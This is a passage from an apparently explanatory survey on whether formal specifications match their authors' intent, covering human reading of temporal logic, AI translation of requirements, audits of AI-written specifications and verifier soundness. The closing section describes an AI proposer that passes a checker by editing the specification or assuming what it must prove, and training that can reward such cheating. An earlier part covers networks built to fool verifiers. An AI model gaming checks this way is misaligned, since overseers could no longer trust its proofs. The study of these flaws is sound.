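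Studies of Z, an older specification notation based on set theory, had similar results. Siu and colleagues report that Rick Vinter and colleagues found in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often used the shortcuts of everyday language, especially when a specification referred to real-world things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a 2014 study of students by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, 89% of answers were correct for recognising symbols, 79% for logical implications and 63% for incomplete operations. The researchers presented this as a more favourable result than Vinter's, but here too accuracy fell when the students had to do more than recognise notation.

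### Do example behaviours help?

If people judge single traces fairly well, a tool could show them some that the specification permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes such a tool, STL Debugger, which generates example signals for a formula so that users can compare them with what they meant. The researchers used it to revise their own formulas for hazardous traffic situations, and found it useful even though they had a background in logic. This is encouraging, but it comes from one expert team.

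*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory as the capture-the-flag study, tested the effect of having people draw example plans. Most of the 55 participants judged ten specifications each in a similar game, this time only as valid or invalid. One group just read the specifications. The other two also had to draw plans that met each specification, either three that won the game before answering "valid" or one that lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

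| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing plans, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people took but did not significantly improve their accuracy. But with about 15 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed even a real improvement of ten percentage points. The bias towards "valid" was not significant this time, so it may depend on how the experimenter asks the question.

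The drawings suggest why examples helped so little. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn plans that correctly met it. They understood the constraints well enough to find permitted plans that won, but did not find one that lost. One participant used the better method of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

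A model checker searches for failures in this way, and could have answered every question in both experiments, because winning is easy to define. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to formalise, such as watching out for cyclists, which they expect people to find harder to check. Every question the owner can state exactly should therefore go to the checker. For example, it can return a run in which the pump starts twice within four steps, but only if the owner thinks to ask whether the requirements permit one.

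Hurley and colleagues also suggest that software choose the examples, showing people a varied set of behaviours that only just satisfy the specification. STL's robustness scores make such behaviours easy to find. But the scores measure only quantities that appear in the formula, so a tool guided by them would find frequent pump starts only by chance. Plotting the finished controller's behaviour, including how it runs the pump, would probably reveal the problem sooner.

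### Templates in restricted English

Another remedy is to limit what people can write. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements written in a fixed sentence structure, with slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. It then converts them to temporal logic by set rules. The refill requirement would read roughly "Whenever level <= 4 the controller shall eventually satisfy level >= 5". The tool supplies the "always", so nobody can leave it out by accident.

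The best evidence for templates comes from experiments with a related approach, property specification patterns, which are ready-made forms for common requirements, such as one event always following another. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two controlled experiments, with 216 participants in total, which found the patterns easier to understand than LTL. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 participants wrote specifications instead, and those written with patterns were more correct overall.

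This seems to conflict with the capture-the-flag result, where English text didn't help, but that text translated a formula symbol by symbol, while a pattern gives a whole requirement one familiar meaning. The tasks also differed. A reader who understands each requirement may still not know what several of them permit together. For example, the two contradictory railway requirements would each fit a template.

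Restricted English can also mislead readers by giving familiar words special meanings. In the 2022 survey by Greenman and colleagues, students used a language in which "after" was the keyword for "in the next state". Some wrote it between two clauses, as in ordinary English, and the tool accepted the result with a different meaning. The instructors later changed the keyword to "next_state". FRET similarly distinguishes "when", which triggers a requirement only at the moment its condition becomes true, from "whenever", which applies it for as long as the condition lasts. An alarm that must sound immediately "when" the level is 2 or less could fall silent one step later, even though the tank is still nearly empty.

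### Choosing between formulas

Siu and colleagues proposed, but did not test, asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they cannot simply answer "yes". *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching website that shows how this could work. The site gives learners an English sentence and several formulas to choose from. The wrong options are based on mistakes people made in the earlier surveys, such as leaving out "always". A learner who picks a wrong formula sees a trace that satisfies either that formula or the correct one, but not both.

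By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions on the site and gotten 23% wrong. Most groups had higher error rates when writing formulas, but this doesn't show that choosing is easier than writing, because the site's total includes questions about single traces.

The same method could test a draft specification. For the refill requirement, a tool could remove the G and look for a trace that only one version accepts, such as a tank that starts at 5, falls to 4 and stays there forever. The owner would only have to judge whether that one run is acceptable, and a "no" would rule out the version without the G.

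### Learning a formula from labelled traces

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this kind of question to find a formula when the user can't write one. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the traces labelled so far. It then computes a trace that the current best guess and another candidate classify differently, and the user labels it. Each label eliminates every formula that disagrees with it, including one of those two. If no trace separates the two, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the other candidate without a query.

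In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one stage the learner's candidate formula is G (pickup → F X deliver), which requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The alternative is G (pickup → X (¬pickup U deliver)), which also forbids a second pickup in between. The learner presents the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, and the user rejects it, which eliminates the first formula. The learner converges on the second after 16 labels.

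Users can also give hints in plain language, for example that a delivery should follow a pickup. Without that hint, the robot example needed 20 labels. Even a wrong hint can't exclude the right formula if the learner uses hints only to decide which candidate formulas to try first.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the learner compared every rival, it identified all 36, using an average of 6.2 labels beyond an initial ten. When it used only traces that could occur in a particular environment, it needed an average of 2.5 additional labels.

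These results come from a simulated user who always labelled traces correctly. One wrong label permanently eliminates the right formula, and the learner then returns either another formula or none. In the symposium survey, 8% of judgements about single traces were wrong. At that rate, a person would label 16 traces without a mistake only about a quarter of the time. At the UK students' error rate of 2%, a person would do so nearly three-quarters of the time. People might make fewer mistakes when they compare a trace with their own wishes instead of a formula, but testing this would require an experiment with real users. Asking about some traces twice would catch slips but not consistent mistakes.

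The learner is also limited to what its traces record. If the traces show only water levels, the owner will probably accept the trace 5, 4, 5, 4, and the learned formula will permit the same wear on the pump.

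## Can AI write the specification too?

The tank's owner may know exactly how the tank should behave and still be unable to write or read the formulas. A language model can translate an English description into temporal logic in seconds, but the model then becomes part of the trusted base. If its formula is wrong, the checker will test every controller against that formula instead of the owner's real requirement.

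Faithfulness is the agreement between a formal specification and what its author meant. Nobody can prove it, because the author's meaning is not a formal object. Researchers estimate it by comparing AI-written specifications with formulas, test cases or judgements they already trust.

### From a sentence to a formula

Early translators parsed restricted English or sorted sentences into known patterns. Language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). A typical prompt lists the names that the formula may use, explains the operators and gives a few worked examples. The model must then identify what triggers each obligation, how long it lasts and which numbers it involves. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call ordinary programs for the arithmetic. These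 convert "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" to seconds, metres and metres per second, and the model puts the results into a formula such as F[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89).

Some sentences have more than one correct translation. Suppose the owner writes, "Whenever the level is 2 or less, the pump must run and the alarm must sound within three steps." The time limit might apply only to the alarm, or to the pump as well. With p for "the pump is on" and a for "the alarm is sounding", the two readings are:

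- Immediate: G (x ≤ 2 → (p ∧ F[0,3] a))
- Delayed: G (x ≤ 2 → (F[0,3] p ∧ F[0,3] a))

The two readings differ when the level falls to 2 at step 10 with the pump off, customers stop drawing, and the pump and alarm both come on at step 12. This trace satisfies the delayed reading and violates the immediate one. Skill in logic isn't enough to determine which reading the owner meant. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives a model credit for some ambiguous requirements only if it returns every reading.

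### How accurate are the translations?

Accuracy depends heavily on the test. Ye and colleagues' model reproduced the reference formula for 81% of the requirements in DeepSTL, an older collection generated from a grammar, while Claude Opus 4.7 managed 66%. On their own harder collection, where 73% of the requirements need a calculation, their model scored 51% in English and 47% in Chinese. No general-purpose model scored above 31%, partly because the scoring rejected correct formulas that named a signal differently. When people judged 100 translations from English by meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 and their model both scored 53%. On about 200 handwritten requirements, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53% and their model 54%.

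*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) reports much higher figures for 500 requirements written by experts in driving, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The four strongest of its seven models got between 81% and 89% right at the first attempt. However, 43 of the requirements leave out something the formula needs, such as a threshold or a deadline. A translator that guessed wrongly on those and got everything else right would score 91.4%, not far above the best result. Ye and Yin argue that stronger translators can't get past this limit, because the information isn't in the text.

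One way to check an AI-written formula is to ask the user. After each attempt by the model, a program translates the formula back into English, and the user either accepts the translation or corrects it. In one example, a projector's blackout blind had to stay closed for the next five minutes. A small model wrote F[0,300] closed, which the program translated as the blind being closed at some point in the next 300 seconds. The user objected that one instant was not enough, and the model changed F to G, which requires the blind to be closed the whole time.

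With this feedback, the four strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2%. The content of the corrections mattered, since the largest model reached only about 90% when told only that its formula was wrong. However, another language model played the user in these runs and decided when a formula was right. Experts reviewed 634 of the accepted formulas and agreed with 629. Real users working with the four strongest models accepted a formula in 154 of 160 sessions. This shows that people can finish the process, but Ye and Yin do not report how many of those 154 formulas were correct.

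If no user is available to answer, a system can withhold doubtful translations. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that scores how well the back-translation matches the original sentence and returns the formula only if the score passes a calibrated threshold. In one example, a judge model gave a translation 40 out of 100 for its time limits and 68 overall, and the system withheld it.

### Limiting the risk of a wrong translation

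Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, go further and bound the risk of issuing a controller that violates what the user meant. Their system, from November 2026, takes requests for a vehicle that drives around a map of coloured regions and obstacles. It synthesises the controller, so the result is correct for whatever formula it receives, and the remaining risk is in the translation. For each request, it goes through four steps:

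1. It asks a language model for an LTL formula ten times, and discards answers that are malformed, use unknown names or contradict themselves.
2. It groups the formulas that are logically equivalent, however differently written, and ranks the groups by size.
3. It takes one formula from each of the k largest groups and joins them with "and".
4. It tries to synthesise a controller for the combined formula, and abstains if it can't.

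The combined formula only has to imply the intended one, because any controller that satisfies the combined formula then satisfies the intended one too. Suppose six of ten answers to the tank owner's request use the delayed reading, three use the immediate one and one leaves out the alarm. With k = 1, the system uses only the delayed reading, and the controller may start the pump too late for an owner who meant the immediate one. With k = 2, the system requires both readings, which is equivalent to the immediate reading because a pump that runs at once also runs within three steps. The controller is then right whichever reading the owner meant. However, stricter formulas are harder to satisfy, and some combinations can't be satisfied at all.

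Calibration sets k in advance, using n requests whose intended formulas are known. For each k, a request counts as a loss of 1 if the system would issue a controller although the combined formula does not imply the intended one. Abstaining counts as 0. Raising k can only reduce the losses, because the combined formula gets stricter and the system also abstains if synthesis failed at any smaller k. The system uses the smallest k for which

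(total losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the owner will accept. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next request as if it were a loss, which is the worst case.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the condition is (total losses + 1) / 100 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most 4 losses. If k = 1 gave 9 losses, k = 2 gave 6 and k = 3 gave 4, the system would use k = 3. If no k met the condition, it would abstain on every request. With fewer than 19 calibration requests, it would always abstain, because 1 / (n + 1) would be above 0.05 even with no losses.

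Bayat and Jungers tested this on 1,126 distinct formulas with 4,736 English versions, using 300 of the formulas for calibration and the other 826 for testing. They averaged the losses over the different English versions of each formula. The results were:

| Method | Requests that got a controller | Requests that got a controller for a formula that does not imply the intended one |
|---|---|---|
| One query, no calibration | 88.5% | 22.7% |
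| α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| α = 0.15 | 84.6% | 13.5% |
| α = 0.20 | 86.3% | 16.4% |
| α = 0.25 | 89.5% | 22.9% |

At α = 0.15, the system chose k = 3 and cut the errors by about two-fifths while issuing nearly as many controllers. But a 15% risk is very high for a pumping station, and at α = 0.10 the system issued no controllers.

The bound limits the chance, across all requests, that the system issues a controller that violates the intended requirement. An owner with a new controller wants to know the chance that an issued controller is wrong, which the bound does not limit. At α = 0.15, the system issued controllers for 84.6% of requests and made errors on 13.5%, so about 16% of the issued controllers had a formula that did not imply the intended one. Some of these controllers may still have behaved acceptably. In principle, a system could abstain on 85% of requests, be wrong on all the others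 and still meet the bound.

As with conformal prediction for simulated runs, the guarantee requires future requests to resemble the calibration set. Formally, the old requests and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The intended formulas in the calibration set must also be correct, and people had reviewed only some of those in this benchmark.

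Asking the same model ten times has limited benefit because its attempts share many errors. Combining every group of answers, instead of using only the largest, raised the share of requests with a usable formula that implied the intended one from 73% to 82%. For most of the other 18%, even all the answers combined were too weak to imply the intended formula.

### What audits of program specifications found

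Researchers have audited AI-written specifications for ordinary programs more thoroughly than those for controllers. A program specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined a pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes programs for the verifier Dafny. On a standard set of programming exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. They caution that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is vacuous, because a postcondition written directly into the program can be meaningful, and a separately defined specification can be trivially true.

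Almost all of the accepted samples (94.7%) had no postcondition. Dafny had checked other properties, such as termination, but it had not proved that the programs' answers were right. The pipeline's example prompt had no postcondition either, and the model probably copied its form. Most of the programs worked, since about 93% of all the samples passed the basic tests, but an owner who took "verified" to mean "proved correct" would have been misled.

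In *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), models had to write specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The researchers ran each specification on inputs and outputs it should accept and on others it should reject. Many of those it should reject came from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and those of two other leading models of early 2026 did so for 51.1% and 57.8%.

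One of the paper's examples is finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. A faulty specification requires only that the number appear at the reported position, so in a search for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it accepts the position of any of the three 20s. GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it had specified wrongly. Of the 187 such problems for which the researchers had programs to compare, it solved 153 in Python. It evidently understood most of these problems but had difficulty stating exactly what counts as a correct answer.

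Real software is harder to specify because a change may affect several functions. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 reported issues in open-source projects. Three language-model auditors then tried to find fault with each specification, for example by writing a wrong program that met it. Averaged over three verification tools, 56% of the specifications passed. The main failure, in 42.5% of cases, was that a specification covered only some of the functions the issue involved. What it said about those functions was usually right, but it left the rest unconstrained. The tank's owner made the same kind of omission by overlooking pump wear.

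The model fixed about 85% of issues whether or not it wrote its own specification and proved its program against it. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, it fixed 95%. Part of that gain came from showing the model which functions to change, but they estimate that the specification itself added about 7 percentage points.

A translator can also be unfaithful by correcting the author's mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered steps of mathematical reasoning to make them false and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. If a prover could prove the translation, the translator had usually replaced the false claim with a true one. All four systems trained specifically for translation did this often, and general-purpose models did it much less.

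In one case, the false claim assumed that 3^x = 5, and the system declared x a natural number when it should have been a real number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the translation was vacuously true. A translation like this could hide a mistake in an engineer's safety argument that the checker could have found in a faithful translation.

### Can a second model catch the errors?

Asking a model whether a formula matches a sentence is the easiest check, but it misses many errors. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that it had written and that had failed a test. When the prompt includes "sort a list", a model may treat the specification as a description of sorting and overlook what it leaves out.

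*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the work between two models. The first describes the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and the second compares that description with the requirement. In one example, a program should remove the front element of a list, but the specification removes the last element instead. The first model described the specification accurately, and the second noticed that it removed the wrong element.

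On 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications, this system scored 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than a single model given the same hints about what to look for. The score is the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. When the first model could see the requirement, which is normally hidden from it, the system caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the bad specifications.

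The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which already did very well alone. That comparison used a variant in which the judge also sees the specification. Even the better variant missed about 5% of the bad Dafny specifications and 12% of the bad Lean ones. The researchers created most of the errors by slightly changing short specifications, so long ones with whole requirements missing may be harder to judge.

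Back-translation can also miss an ambiguity that survives translation in both directions. The owner's original sentence about the pump and alarm is a reasonable English version of either formula. If the first model produced that sentence from the delayed reading, the second model would find a perfect match, and so would an owner who had meant the immediate reading. Showing the owner the slow-start trace would settle which reading they meant.

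### Running the specification on examples

Test cases can check a formula without relying on anyone's reading of a description. A program can evaluate an STL formula on a recorded signal, so an owner could collect good and bad runs of the tank and check that the formula accepts the good ones and rejects the bad ones. The bad runs are essential because a wrong formula can still accept every good run. In Verus-SpecGym, GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid example for 76.6% of problems, but the figure fell to 57.8% when they also had to reject the invalid ones. A plant's normal records contain few bad runs, so engineers would have to simulate them or draw them by hand.

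Program specifications can be harder to run, because a postcondition may refer to infinitely many values. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solve this in *AuxSpec* by having a model write each postcondition in two forms, one suited to proof and one that a computer can run. A Lean proof then shows that the two are equivalent, so tests of the second form also apply to the first. The proof can't show that either form is what the author wanted. An expert reviewed 300 problems that had passed the tests and language-model judges, and found 9 with the same misunderstanding in both forms. Of 100 specifications that the finished models had written and the automatic checks had accepted, reviewers found 10 wrong.

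Testing a program doesn't show whether its specification is right. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs from their own pipeline that had passed both verification and hidden tests. Only 535 also passed a set of checks that included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Many of the others were probably good programs whose specifications were too weak, or otherwise too inaccurate, to guarantee that the programs were correct.

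### Separate authors and human approval

Two of these pipelines make it harder for an AI system to weaken the specification that its own design must meet. The pipeline from Vempaty and colleagues assigns the specification and the program to separate agents, and AuxSpec locks the specification before a model starts on the program. However, a second agent built on the same model does little to reduce the errors that both agents share. Every agent in Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline used Claude Opus 4.7, and between 11% and 15% of the pipeline's fully verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. Faulty specifications may not explain all of these failures.

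A second translator is more useful the more independent its errors are from the first's. Suppose two translators each get 10% of requirements wrong, and a tool checks whether their formulas are equivalent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of requirements, and the tool still catches those unless both make the same mistake. If they always make the same mistakes, their formulas always agree and the error rate stays at 10%. Two different models, or a model and a person, are likely to fall in between.

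A person can make the final decision, but how reliable their approval is depends on what they are shown. For people who can't read formulas, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes having the model explain which phrase each part of the formula came from, and drawing the formula as a timeline. The timeline seems safer because a program produces it from the formula alone. The model's explanation may describe what the formula should mean instead of what it does mean, because the model was also given the requirement, as the claimcheck results suggest.

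### When every check shares the misunderstanding

Suppose the owner copies a limit of 15 pump starts an hour from the motor's manual into the requirements. The manufacturer means 15 starts in any period of 60 minutes, but the translator reads it as 15 starts in each hour on the clock. A controller could then start the pump every other minute from 12:31 to 12:59 and again from 13:01 to 13:29. That is 15 starts in each clock hour, but 30 in less than 60 minutes.

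If the owner also has clock hours in mind, all the remedies can fail at once. Ten queries may all produce the same formula, and its back-translation will match what the owner believes. The owner will label the example runs by the same rule and approve the result. The motor may then overheat even though the proof is valid.

The correction has to come from a source that does not rely on the owner's sentence, since more checks of the same kind won't help. In Verus-SpecGym, for example, rival contestants exposed errors that the official tests had missed. For the pump, the source could be the manufacturer, a technician who has replaced such motors, or a temperature sensor on the motor during its first weeks of use.

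## What if the model of the world or the checker is wrong?

Every proof about the tank assumes that customers draw at most 1 unit per step. Suppose a new housing estate joins the supply, and customers can now draw 3. Under the first controller, the level can fall from 5 to 2 in one step while the pump is off. The pump then comes on and adds 2 units per step, but customers take 3, so the level falls to 1 and then to 0. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a tank with smaller draws.

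### Allowing for more than you expect

The simplest protection is to assume larger draws than anyone expects. The model only needs to give a range that contains the actual draw. If the range is wide enough and the rest of the model is right, the model over-approximates the real tank, like the sets that reachability tools compute. Any LTL requirement proved for the model then also holds for the tank.

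The cost is that a wider range makes the requirements harder to meet, and sometimes impossible:

| Largest draw assumed | Can a controller meet the level and refill requirements? | Can it also rest the pump for four steps after each stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |

With draws of up to 2, the first controller still keeps the level between 3 and 6. But if the level reaches 3 and customers keep drawing 2, the pump only replaces what they take, so the tank never refills. A more cautious controller could run the pump at every level up to 6. It would keep the level between 5 and 8 and meet both requirements.

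The four-step rest then becomes impossible. Customers can take 8 units during the rest, so the pump can safely stop only when the level is 9. But they can also bring the level to exactly 8 while the pump is running, and one more step of pumping could take it to 10. If customers can draw 3 units per step, they can outpace the pump indefinitely. A better controller wouldn't help, and the owner would need a bigger pump.

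### Comparing the model with the plant

Conformance testing compares the real system's recorded behaviour with the behaviour the model allows. For the tank, an engineer would log the level and the pump setting at every step. A fall from 5 to 4 with the pump off fits the original model, but a fall from 5 to 2 does not.

One mismatch proves the model wrong, but a log without mismatches is evidence only about the conditions it recorded. If customers draw 3 units on one day in a thousand, independently of other days, there is a 97% chance that a 30-day log contains no such day. A model can also match every log by allowing too much. If the modelled level could jump from any value to any other, no recording would contradict the model, but no controller could pass either. When engineers accept controllers by proof, the dangerous mistake is to leave out something the plant can do, because the proof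 doesn't cover it.

Engineers can continue the comparison after installation. A monitor can calculate each draw from two successive levels and the pump setting, and raise an alarm if the draw exceeds the assumed limit. The controller affects whether the alarm comes in time. Under the first controller, a draw of 3 can leave the tank at 2, which is two steps from empty if such draws continue. Under the cautious controller, the same draw leaves at least 4, so operators or a backup system have four steps to act.

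### Can AI write the model?

A model of a tank needs only a few numbers, but software with many interacting parts can take months to model. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They had to model eleven real systems in TLA+, a language based on temporal logic that engineers use for programs whose parts run at the same time. The systems range from a simple lock in an operating system to databases that keep copies of their data on several servers.

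The benchmark has four stages. A parser checks the model's syntax, and a model checker then tries to run it. Next, the benchmark compares the model with recordings of the real program. Finally, the model checker tests whether the model meets the system's requirements, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock.

*Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a May 2026 article from SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers, reports that leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on conformance to the real code and 41% on the requirements. They did well on simple locks and much worse on large distributed systems.

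Many of the models described the textbook version of a system instead of its code. When the researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its servers in agreement, it produced something close to the specification in the original Raft paper. In another case, Claude Sonnet modelled how servers in the coordination system ZooKeeper elect a leader. If a real server receives a message from a later election round, it updates its own round number and then processes the message. In Claude's model, the server could not process such a message, although servers receive them in every election. A proof based on that model would leave out much of what the servers actually do.

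These scores are for language models without much help. SIGOPS also reports that Specula, an AI agent that can run the code and revise its model, gets full marks on the benchmark's current conformance and requirement tests. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent adds logging to the real program, records runs, and repairs its model until the model can reproduce them. The agent could make the model fit the recordings by allowing almost anything, so Specula also checks each repaired model against the system's requirements.

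One such repair involved Kudu, which also uses Raft. To reproduce a recorded run, the agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The model then matched the recording, but a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on. The model checker found this violation, and the correct repair deletes entries only when they conflict with the new ones.

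Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and the researchers reproduced all of them in the real code. This is strong evidence that its models are useful for finding bugs, but acceptance by proof needs more. Replaying a counterexample can expose a false alarm, but a behaviour missing from the model produces no counterexample to replay. An agent might also mistake a real bug for a modelling error and remove the faulty behaviour from the model. Cheng and colleagues expect the recordings to expose this mistake, but that works only if a recording contains the behaviour. In one SysMoBench run, the recordings never included one of a lock's operations, so the benchmark could not test that part of the model.

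### Rounding errors

Even a perfect model of the plant does not help if the checker accepts false proofs. For neural networks, one common cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101.

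Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier's proof can be false because the verifier assumes exact arithmetic. They tested image classifiers that a verifier had certified as safe against small changes to particular images, and found changes within the permitted range that altered the classification when the network ran. Different software for running the same network produced different rounding errors, so the result could depend on which software the owner installed.

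They also showed that false proofs are easier to produce if an attacker can choose the network itself. An owner who accepts networks from an untrusted proposer gives a potential attacker that choice. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

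A safety margin can help, but only if the owner has a proof that it is large enough. For example, if a valve command must not exceed 1.2 and the total rounding error cannot exceed 0.001, it is enough to prove that the exact result never exceeds 1.199. Guessing the 0.001 would be unsafe, because a hostile proposer could design a network that magnifies rounding errors. Jia and Rinard recommend including rounding in the proof or avoiding the problem by using networks that compute with integers. Szász and colleagues warn that verifying what a deployed network computes takes much more computation than verifying its idealised version.

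### How often do verifiers make mistakes?

Ordinary programming errors also cause false proofs. In the 2023 neural-network verification competition, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found these results unsound because of errors in how Marabou used another solver.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) made such errors easier to catch. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to give wrong answers at chosen inputs that the usual searches for counterexamples tend to miss. The networks contained 206 of these hidden counterexamples, and a verifier that reported a proof for any of those cases had to be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT). They also included ordinary cases, because otherwise a verifier could pass by never reporting a proof.

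In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, according to Ladner and colleagues. The break-even point is just under 94%, so a tool still gains points on average by reporting a proof that has a 95% chance of being correct. That may be reasonable for a competition, but the owner of a pumping station should want far fewer false proofs than one in 20.

Rounding complicates the scoring too. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the conditions by a small amount, so one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for disproving the same property. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output missed its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had reported a proof because of it.

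### Proofs that a small program can check

As in Necula's scheme, the owner can require a written proof and trust the small program that checks it instead of the large verifier that found it. This small program, often called a proof kernel, can be short enough for people to examine closely or for another tool to verify.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example. A solver reports that no true-or-false values of x and y can satisfy all four of these conditions:

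1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true, which would violate condition 2, so x must be true. Condition 3 then requires y to be true, which violates condition 4. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, and the checker only has to apply them. Certificates for real problems can have millions of steps, but each step is just as simple.

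Proofs about neural networks can use a similar method for inequalities. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them is false. For example, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 1 and x + y ≤ 2 cannot all hold, because combining them gives 0 ≥ 1. The independent checker for Marabou's proofs tests sums of this kind, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a machine-checked proof that the checker's core is sound. Marabou also has a built-in checker, but according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it uses rounded arithmetic, so it could make the same kind of rounding errors it is supposed to catch.

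Small checkers can be wrong too. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. To address this, he had AI agents build two separate checkers for most kinds of certificate and prove each one sound. One comes from Isabelle, which has a small kernel of its own, and the other is a faster program in Rust. For some certificates, both must agree before the system counts a result as certified. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications.

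The two checkers are not completely independent. The agents that wrote the Rust version read the Isabelle one, so a misunderstanding in the Isabelle specification could affect both. Philipp publishes a list of everything the user still has to trust, including compilers and the programs that read input files. Errors in these parts can matter as much as errors in the proof rules. An early proof for one checker did not cover the code that printed its verdict, so a deliberately altered version that printed "verified" for every rejected certificate still passed verification. Philipp then extended the proof to cover which verdict the program gives.

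### Where verified systems failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that had machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and disks, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months, the researchers found none in the verified protocols, although unverified systems often have bugs there.

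Several of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network. One server treated the result of a single read as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

Three systems are a small sample, but the results suggest that proofs greatly reduce errors in the parts they cover. The connecting code was usually a few hundred lines, so testing it thoroughly is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the tank, the equivalent code reads the gauge and switches the pump. If it reported the level in the wrong units, the verified controller would still follow its specification but would act on an incorrect level.

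### Freezing the specification

A proposer that can edit the problem given to the checker could get a bad controller accepted even if the checker has no bugs. If it changed the modeled tank's largest possible draw from 1 to 0, a controller that never ran the pump would pass, because the level would stay at 5. It could also weaken a requirement, or tell the checker to assume the fact it was supposed to prove.

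These shortcuts matter more when developers train AI systems to pass a verifier, because training can then reward cheating. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained language models to write programs and proofs, and used a separate audit that could overrule the verifier. The audit rejected any submission whose specification differed from the original, and checked for instructions that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. A submission that altered the specification scored below any legitimate partial proof, and one that assumed what it was supposed to prove scored below submitting nothing.

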